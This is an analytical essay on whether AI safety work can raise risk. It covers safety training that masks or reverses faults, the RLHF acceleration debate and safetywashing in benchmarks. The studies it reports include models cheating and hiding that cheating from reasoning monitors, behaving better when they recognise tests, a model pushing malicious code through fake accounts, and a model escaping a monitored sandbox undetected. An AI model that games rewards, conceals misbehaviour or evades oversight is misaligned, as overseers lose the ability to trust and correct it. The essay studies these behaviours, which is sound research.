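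Even a much longer safe record would be evidence only about R₁, the risk with the safety work. A low R₁ limits how much the work can have added to the risk, since R₁ − R₀ can't be larger than R₁, where R₀ is the risk without the work. But it doesn't show whether the work raised or lowered the risk. If R₁ is 1%, safety work might have reduced the risk from 5% or doubled it from 0.5%.

Researchers can measure some of the steps by which safety work might change total risk, such as how often reviewers miss planted faults in a model's work. But they have to use judgment to estimate how a change in that rate would affect the chance of catastrophe, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

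## Safety training that makes a model worse or only makes it look better

If R means how often a model shows a particular fault, not the world's total risk, researchers can measure both R₁ and R₀ by comparing copies of the model trained with and without a safety method.

A reversal occurs when safety training makes a fault more common. Masking occurs when the test result improves but the fault remains. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes files without permission, and its developer tries several kinds of safety training. The figures below are invented.

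| Result of training | Deletes files in tests | Deletes files in real use |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 20% | 20% |
| Repair | 2% | 2% |
| Masking | 2% | 20% |
| Reversal | 30% | 30% |
| Reversal with masking | 2% | 30% |

Three of the trained agents score 2% in tests, although one is much safer than before, one is unchanged and one is worse. To tell them apart, the developer needs a second measurement that the training did not directly influence. Masking alone doesn't make an agent more dangerous, but it can mislead a developer who relies on the test. In practice, training often removes part of a fault and hides some of what is left.

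### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, gives the results of the small training run in which a penalty for cheating affected the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in that reasoning over the course of training, so someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating far less. The run did not contribute to any released model.

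Google's second measurement was of the model's solutions, where features associated with cheating became 26% more common during the same training. Google also compared the solutions with the reasoning behind them and found that the share of cheats the model had not mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times in a set of tasks at the start, and cheating then rose by 26%, as the telltale features did. The number of cheats it left unmentioned would have risen from 112 out of 1,000 to about 459 out of 1,260, roughly four times as many. This estimate is rough because a solution can have a telltale feature without being a cheat.

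Google also looked at a comparable run in which the part of the system that gave penalties no longer had access to the reasoning. Words about cheating stayed about as frequent throughout that run. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its cheating, which is masking. The evidence for a reversal is weaker, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards, can make cheating more common without any such penalty. The 26% rise might therefore have happened anyway. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

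A second measurement may not exist when a model is released. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because there was no benchmark for this ability yet.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) offers a theory of why penalties can lead to concealment. An agent earns a reward for completing a task and loses some of that reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training favors breaking the rule whenever the extra reward for doing so, g, is greater than the chance of detection, q, times the penalty, L.

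For example, suppose breaking the rule is worth 10 points and the penalty is 50. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 15 points, so the agent scores higher by obeying the rule. If further training makes the agent harder to catch and the detection rate falls to 10%, the expected penalty drops to 5 points, and training now rewards breaking the rule even though the rule, the penalty and the monitor haven't changed. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor would help without removing the incentive.

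This argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly real models respond to it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Researchers might eventually use a method like this to measure how much of the pressure from a given penalty is toward honest work and how much is toward concealment.

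### Faults that return with a cue

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models that had learned to write insecure computer code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies that other researchers had proposed:

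- **Dilution** mixes the bad examples with a larger number of good ones.
- **Later training** gives the model good examples after the bad ones.
- **Inoculation** adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behavior seem requested or acceptable, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally.

All three remedies greatly reduced misalignment on the usual test questions. Dubiński and colleagues then altered the questions to resemble the bad training examples. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

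The table shows this result beside others from the same paper. The third row shows results for a method related to inoculation, in which each request for insecure code included a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

| Remedy and bad examples | Model | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution to 20%, poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
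| Dilution to 20%, insecure code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Educational reason, insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 good examples afterwards, insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The standard test has eight questions, and the researchers sampled 100 answers to each. If all 800 answers are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the rate of bad answers, but this limit applies only to questions like those eight, not to questions that mention fishing.

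Diluting the insecure code in the training data reduced the underlying fault much less than later training on good examples did. When insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 25.0% of the questions with a cue, and reducing the share to 20% lowered this only to 22.3%. GPT-4.1 improved somewhat more, from 43.3% to 31.2%. On ordinary questions, the models looked almost clean throughout. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards repaired most of the fault, leaving a rate of only 0.41% on questions with a cue. That was about ten times the rate on ordinary questions, so a small part of the fault remained hidden.

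In one experiment, inoculation made a model behave better in some conditions and worse in others. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same unusual format as those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation, which adds an instruction to the bad examples during training, stopped this completely in four of ten training runs and reduced it to 1% or less in three more. But when the researchers gave the inoculated models the same instruction after training, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Some did so even when instructed not to adopt an unexpected character.

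Whether inoculation does net harm depends on the share w of relevant conversations that include the instruction used in training. If the inoculated model claims to be Hitler in all of those and none of the others, its overall rate is w, so inoculation makes things worse only if w is above 31%, the rate without inoculation. For misaligned answers in general, the rate without inoculation was 11%. Inoculated models gave such answers 6% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it, so their overall rate is 6% + 7% × w, which exceeds 11% only if w is above about 71%.

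A developer would have little reason to use that exact instruction in a product, so w would normally be close to zero and inoculation would help. But w could be much larger if the cue is ordinary, like a request for code. The calculation also treats all misaligned answers as equally bad, but a rare cue could still matter if it tends to appear in the most important work.

Dubiński and colleagues say the remedies may still be worth using. The remedies often eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions and lowered its rate when a cue was present. The researchers warn that a developer whose model passes a test may wrongly conclude that the misalignment is gone.

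The experiments support this warning well. The researchers trained several copies of most models, and copies trained on secure code gave close to zero misaligned answers even with a cue, so the cue alone was not enough to cause misalignment. But the effect was not universal, since GPT-4o trained on insecure code with an educational reason gave only 0.3% misaligned answers when the question included a similar reason. Inoculation also worked better when GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers. The instruction from training then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

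All of these models learned from deliberately bad data in small, artificial experiments. The results show that a model can still have a fault when a test finds none, but they can't show how many released models have one.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers when it tries a question several times or sees it in different forms. It takes little human effort because nobody has to supply the correct answers. But a model can be consistently wrong, so the training might strengthen faults that the model shows reliably.

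In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They deliberately gave copies of seven open models one of four faults, which produced 108 flawed models. They measured each fault before and after applying seven methods of consistency training.

Whether the methods helped depended on the fault. Two of the seven reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) in 80% of runs. Two reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews showed little systematic change. But all seven methods increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, more often than they reduced it. They reduced it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

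The sycophancy result is a reversal. For one method it was also a paradoxical effect, because that method trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has suggested a wrong one, which should reduce sycophancy. The drops in reward hacking look like repair. The drops in emergent misalignment are harder to classify, because a model can do well on ordinary questions and still fail on questions that resemble its bad training data.

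Africa and Mani also worked out that training a model on the highest-scoring of its own answers should strengthen a fault if faulty answers score higher than the others, and weaken it if they score lower. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer 30% of the time, and is trained on the highest-scoring of three answers to each question. If sycophantic answers always score higher than the others, the chance that it is trained on one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they always score lower, it is trained on one only when all three are sycophantic, which has a chance of 0.3³, or about 3%.

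This was only part of the explanation. Training the models on their own answers, without choosing among them, accounted for much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, though choosing and revising answers did contribute to the rise in sycophancy. Developers could check in advance whether bad answers tend to score higher, but they would miss the effects that don't come from choosing answers.

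This is a strong design for finding the sign of the effect, since it covers many models, most of them with five separate training runs. But the share of runs that improved is a crude measure, because it counts a tiny increase in a fault the same as a large one. The sycophancy test was also narrow. It checked whether models that had learned to confirm users' correct answers to greatest common divisor problems would also confirm incorrect ones. Sycophancy about a user's business plan or medical worries might respond differently.

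### Results that change with the setting

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from users who reward bad advice. They trained 11 models further in three simulated settings. Half of the simulated users preferred answers that told them what they wanted to hear, such as encouragement to start smoking, and the other half preferred sensible advice. Another AI model rated how harmful the answers were to each group.

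| Setting | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|
| Life coach for people with personal problems | −0.84 |
| General assistant giving advice on a risky choice | +0.81 |
| General assistant answering political questions | +0.72 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that larger models always learned to do less harm, and +1 would mean that they always learned to do more. Larger models were safer as life coaches but more harmful in the other two settings. Further experiments traced the difference to features of the settings, including the model's role and whether it had to infer which users wanted approval. The life coach received an explicit description of vulnerable users, while the general assistant had to identify them from how they wrote.

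This comparison is between large and small models, although the title refers to safety training. All 11 models had already been trained as assistants, and large models differ from small ones in many ways besides safety. To find the effect of safety training, researchers would need to compare copies of the same model with and without it in each setting. The study shows that the direction of a relationship can change from one setting to another, but not that safety training caused a reversal.

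Eshuijs and colleagues also gathered more direct evidence about safety tests by checking whether scores on seven existing benchmarks predicted how much harm a model would learn in each of the three settings. Only 3 of the 21 correlations were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Scores on a benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) predicted almost nothing in any setting. Good scores on a sycophancy benchmark were associated with less harm from the general assistant that gave advice (a correlation of −0.87). A model's safety score before further training is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards.

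Alignment work might also help in one language and do harm in another. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations of AI agents talking in groups, and varied how many of the agents had prompts telling them to behave ethically. The study did not give any of the models safety training. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, was looking for something like a problem seen in treatment, where offenders learn to express remorse but don't change how they act.

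In the first study, groups of ten agents held 150 conversations in English or Japanese. Fukui combined several signs of unhealthy group behavior into one index. Increasing the share of agents with ethical instructions lowered the index in English by 1.84 standard deviations but raised it in Japanese by 0.77. In a second study of 16 languages, the instructions had the intended effect in eight and either did harm or had no effect in the rest.

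The Japanese result, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire", would be a reversal if it held up, but the English benefit is much better established. If the instructions had no effect, the probability of a result like the Japanese one would be 3.8%. That is just below the usual 5% threshold, and of the results that pass the threshold, those that barely pass are the most likely to have the wrong sign. In a later study with three families of models, the English benefit appeared in all three, but the Japanese harm depended on the model. In the 16-language result, the group of eight includes languages with no effect, so it doesn't show eight reversals.

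Fukui also claims that the instructions had an effect similar to masking. In 15 of the 16 languages, they increased a measure of "internal dissociation", a gap between what the agents expressed and other signs of their state. To reduce such problems, Fukui instructed some agents to think as individuals, but those agents became the main source of both the dissociation and the unhealthy group behavior. The importance of these results depends on whether measures borrowed from the treatment of people describe anything important in AI agents. Fukui planned the studies in advance, which guards against picking out convenient results but can't show whether the measures are meaningful for AI agents.

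The practical warning is still reasonable, because a company that tests its safety instructions only in English doesn't know what they do in Japanese. But the study examined instructions given to groups of agents, so it can't support the broader claim that alignment training makes models worse in half of the world's languages.

### Safety training that carried over

Some safety training improves behavior in situations very different from the ones it covered. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced a dilemma itself. Its rate of misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

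This is better evidence of repair than an improvement on familiar questions would be, because advising someone else is a different task from resisting temptation. The researchers also found apparent masking when they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. Judged by the test score alone, both methods would have looked better than no training, although only one had a wider benefit.

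The experiments also bear on whether stories of AI doom in the training data make models behave badly, a concern that Schmied thought unlikely to be a major factor. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about well-behaved AIs improved behavior, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. If stories about good AIs can improve a model, stories about bad ones could plausibly make it worse, though the effect might not be symmetrical. Safety researchers' writing is also only part of the text about AI in training data, which includes a great deal of news and science fiction.

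A direct test would be to train several copies of a model from scratch, some with extra text about misaligned AI and some with the same amount of unrelated text. Researchers should compare the copies before and after the usual safety training, which might remove any difference. They should also test research papers and fiction separately, because a paper that explains how an AI deceived its developers might have a different effect from a novel in which an AI triumphs by deceiving them.

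Consistency training made little difference to one of the four faults that Africa and Mani studied, and a cue had little effect on GPT-4o in one of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. These null results, together with the successes at Anthropic, show that changing a model's training does not normally backfire. None of these studies sampled safety methods at random, so the share of studies that found harm can't be used as a base rate.

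### Models that recognize tests

In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both Anthropic and AISI found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested afterwards, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested.

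These explanations correspond to repair and masking. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish them if the later model recognizes more of the tests as tests and behaves better when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it recognizes and 30% of those it doesn't. If it recognizes 20% of the tests, its overall rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. If a later version recognizes 80%, the overall rate falls to 10%, even though the rates for recognized and unrecognized tests haven't changed.

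UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the example above, recognizing 96% of the tests would lower the measured rate to 6%, again with no improvement in the model. But a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior, so the AISI figure doesn't show how large the distortion is.

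Evidence about behavior is harder to find. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators examined signals inside the model as well as what it wrote. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

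A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect could be. The experiment gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
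|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 87% less than the older one with the sentence and 40% less without it. The newer model probably improved, but a test it could easily recognize would have made the improvement look more than twice as large. The experiment used one task and took only a couple of days, and the author calls the findings very tentative. The two models also differ in more than their safety training, so the table can't show what caused the change.

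Wider tests illustrate another way to overestimate an improvement. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most tasks in a new benchmark, and the few cases that graders had marked as cheating looked at first like mistakes. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers used in its code. It also exploited a scoring flaw in a task that was not designed as a trap.

Recognizing that a situation is simulated doesn't always improve a model's behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important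 evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is fake. Developers who dismiss such cases could underestimate the fault.

Test recognition can therefore distort results in either direction. Comparing two copies of one model removes the problem only if both recognize tests equally often and respond in the same way. Safety training could break this condition. Baum argues that if the training takes place mainly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to follow the rules there but not in ordinary work.

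Other ways of checking a model are also becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A clean written record is weaker evidence about a model that can work out more without writing anything down.

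Results can also depend on which attempts researchers count. In one AISI test, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated secure environment while a monitor watched their actions. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. In 45% of the remaining runs, it escaped without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore succeeded in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure is more useful for judging what the model could do if it tried, and the 16% figure for judging what it did when asked. Training that made the model refuse more often could lower the 16% figure without changing the 45% figure.

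A fairer comparison would test copies of the model with and without the safety training on two sets of tasks, one obviously artificial and the other as close as possible to ordinary work. Suppose the training cuts misbehavior from 30% to 5% on the artificial tasks but only from 30% to 25% on the realistic ones. Most of the improvement would then appear only on the artificial tasks. If misbehavior on the realistic tasks instead rose to 35%, the training would have made the model behave worse on them, which the artificial tasks alone would not have shown. This design still needs realistic tasks that the model doesn't recognize as tests, and those are becoming harder to make.

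## Safety research that speeds up AI capabilities

A safety method can work as intended in a model and still raise the world's total risk, because it may help companies build more powerful AI sooner. Faster progress leaves less time to deal with the dangers of each new generation of systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each capability level for safety work before stronger ones replace them.

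In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn that safety research can also improve general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, reasoning and decision making. They call these side effects capabilities externalities. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being only as confident as the evidence justifies) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Improving accuracy makes a model more capable, so they suggest working on calibration and honesty instead. They also cite training on human preferences, the idea behind RLHF, as a source of externalities, because users prefer smarter models.

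### Balancing safety against capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers measure and report each new method's effect on both its safety goal and general capabilities. A method makes real progress if it improves safety by more than the usual growth in capabilities would have. More cautious researchers would choose methods with almost no effect on capabilities. For example, more accurate image models are usually better at anomaly detection (recognizing unusual inputs), but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model more accurate.

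The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that follows a similar principle. It ranks leading models on capability and on risky behavior in separate tables, so a company can't rise in the risk table merely by doing well on capability tests.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require them, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. Another objection is that a well-intentioned company should race ahead so that it builds powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and they think the same resources might do more good in safety research.

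Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, disagrees with judging work by its ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. A project that produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress has a better ratio than one that produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, but Christiano would choose the second. He would instead subtract X times the capabilities progress from the safety progress, where X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of capabilities progress. If X is 2, the first project scores 1 and the second scores 8. The first scores higher only if X is above 9.

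The two sides also disagree about what counts as speeding up capabilities. Christiano argues that unreliable and dishonest systems are hard to sell, so almost any work that fixes them will attract customers and investment. A defender of the Hendrycks and Mazeika approach answered that a more valuable product isn't necessarily more intelligent, and that the commercial effect is small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. Tests of a model's accuracy can't detect a rise in investment, which is the main issue in the dispute over RLHF.

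### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capabilities. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined the results into the single score that explained the most variation between models (71%). They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

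| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that people would rate highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
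| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table were about as strongly correlated with general capability as tests designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues found the same for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether or not the intent is to mislead.

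Small differences in how calibration is measured can greatly change its correlation with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of over 0.95 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

These correlations show that more capable models tend to score higher on many safety tests. The study does not measure capabilities externalities, which are the effects of safety work on capabilities. Suppose a training method makes any model more honest without changing its capabilities. If only the richest companies use the method, and they also train the largest models, honesty will rise with capability across the industry even though the method has no externality. A low correlation doesn't prove that a method has no externality either. To measure the externality, researchers would need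 to train copies of one model with and without the method and compare their capabilities.

A safety property can still be important when the correlation is high. Ren and colleagues suggest that if a property improves as models grow, researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth won't solve.

Newer studies have found similar patterns. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same safety property. The relationship with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of refusing harmful requests were an exception. Models that did better on these also tended to refuse more harmless requests, which suggests that the models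 differed in caution more than in capability. The overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that such correlations can depend heavily on which models are tested and how a test is scored. It examines tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognized as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same knowledge test, down from 0.85 in the first nine models tested. Two safety tests also seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but this pattern disappeared across 18 models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat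 models, so their weaker correlations could also change with a different set.

More capable models don't always score higher on safety, even within one company. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often scored lower on safety in tests involving dangerous biological knowledge.

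### The dispute over RLHF

OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. In January 2023, Christiano defended the earlier research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where the post appeared, replied at length in the comments.

Christiano mainly argues that researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder alignment problems. Training with human feedback reveals which problems remain, such as a model learning to mislead the people who rate it. Several more ambitious proposals also need a way for models to learn from human judgments that are expensive to collect. Before 2017, most researchers Christiano spoke to thought this was impractical, so the work aimed partly to show that it could be done.

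Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and was therefore mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success. Christiano disagreed, saying that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and trained to talk directly with its users. He thought supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations, would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought supervised training gave developers much less control than RLHF over what a chatbot said, including less control over the kind of controversial remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots.

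OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, which allows a partial comparison of the two methods. Christiano saw real but modest differences between the models on similar tasks. One commenter, however, found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT far better. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have used different data for the newer model.

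A few weeks later, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had insulted and threatened users. As an outsider, Habryka could only guess how Microsoft had trained it, but believed that it had not used RLHF and that the result was not commercially viable. Other commenters blamed poor supervised training, since Sydney often repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. The best test would have been to give users two versions of the same model, one trained with RLHF and one with good supervised training.

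The effect of RLHF research also depends on whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano was sure that they would have sooner or later, and thought that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that the team's leader, John Schulman, was also partly motivated by safety. He also said that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. That claim overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind had trained with RLHF and described in September 2022. But Habryka also underestimated the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which was about two and a half years rather than a year and a half, so rivals do seem to have been slow to adopt the method.

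Habryka also recalled that supporters of RLHF used to argue that it couldn't be very valuable commercially, since companies would otherwise have been working on it. Safety researchers could have brought RLHF forward by years if companies had overlooked its value, but they probably made less difference if companies were waiting until their models were good enough to make it worthwhile.

Work that brings a method forward by two years can do both good and harm, and one has to compare the two. Another commenter overlooked this in arguing that Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano's defense depends on the benefit of having RLHF two years earlier, so that researchers could begin work on the next problems before it mattered much commercially.

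That benefit was smaller than Christiano had hoped. Much of the planned follow-up research, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, didn't work well with the models of the time. He had expected it to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. Christiano considers this the best argument that the RLHF work did little good.

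Christiano also argues that holding back RLHF would have delayed AI progress less than it seems. If people had kept underestimating what AI could do, they might have invested less at first and then much more once they realized their mistake. Progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later, when the systems were more dangerous. This is plausible, but it depends on a later surge making up for most of the early delay.

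### How much time RLHF may have cost

The commenters tried to quantify the acceleration. All the figures below are guesses. They date from early 2023, except the last, which Christiano added to the post long after writing it.

| Quantity | Guess | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment in AI because of ChatGPT | $10 billion | Habryka |
| Total investment in AI in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Habryka |
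| Acceleration from 2–5% more investment | 1–2 weeks | Christiano |
| Acceleration if the increase lasts one year | Under 1 week | Christiano |
| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| Acceleration from releasing ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
| Acceleration from Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |

$10 billion is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion. Christiano did not explain exactly how he converted this into one to two weeks, but his estimate can be checked against a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In that model, quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the pace of progress. If investment works the same way, 2% more makes progress about 1% faster and 5% more makes it about 2.5% faster. That saves between half a week and 1.3 weeks over a year, so the extra investment would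 have to last around two years to save Christiano's one to two weeks.

Habryka's estimate is higher partly because he thought the money that followed ChatGPT was three to five times as likely as other AI spending to speed up the most advanced systems. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

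The total investment figure was also uncertain. One commenter thought $200–500 billion was far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. At that total, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase instead of 2–5%, although someone who believed the lower total might also lower the $10 billion estimate.

Most of these figures describe the impact of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would attribute a much smaller share to RLHF, since he thought supervised training could have produced nearly the same result.

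In a separate discussion, Christiano estimated the effect of the whole safety field. If 10% of AI researchers work on safety and none of them worry about advancing capabilities, Christiano would expect them to speed up progress by less than 1%. Christiano reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and computing power also limits progress. Safety researchers should add less because they aren't trying to speed things up. Over ten years, a 1% acceleration would make AI arrive about five weeks sooner.

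This estimate treats safety researchers as average contributors. One commenter objected that these researchers have had some of the most valuable ideas in the field, and gave Christiano's own work on human feedback as an example. If a few ideas account for most of the acceleration, the typical safety project could have almost no effect on capabilities while safety research as a whole has a large one.

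### Weighing safety gained against time lost

Suppose a method directly reduces the risk of catastrophe by B and brings dangerous AI forward by T months, and each extra month of preparation would reduce the risk by v. The method changes the risk by T × v − B overall, so it backfires if this is above zero.

Suppose a lab invents a method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably. The method directly reduces the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, but it also attracts investment that makes dangerous AI arrive half a month sooner.

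| Value of one month's delay | Cost of lost time | Direct benefit | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.05 points | 0.2 points | −0.15 points |
| 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | +0.3 points |

The method does more harm than good if a month's delay is worth more than 0.4 points. If the method instead brings AI forward by 12 weeks, the middle of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, that threshold falls to about 0.07 points. People who agree on how well the method works can therefore disagree about whether to develop it.

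The total risk limits how large v can plausibly be. If each month of delay reduced risk by 1 percentage point, a year would reduce it by 12 points, which is more than the total for someone who puts the risk at 10%. That person could still think the first month reduces risk by 1 point if later months reduce it by less.

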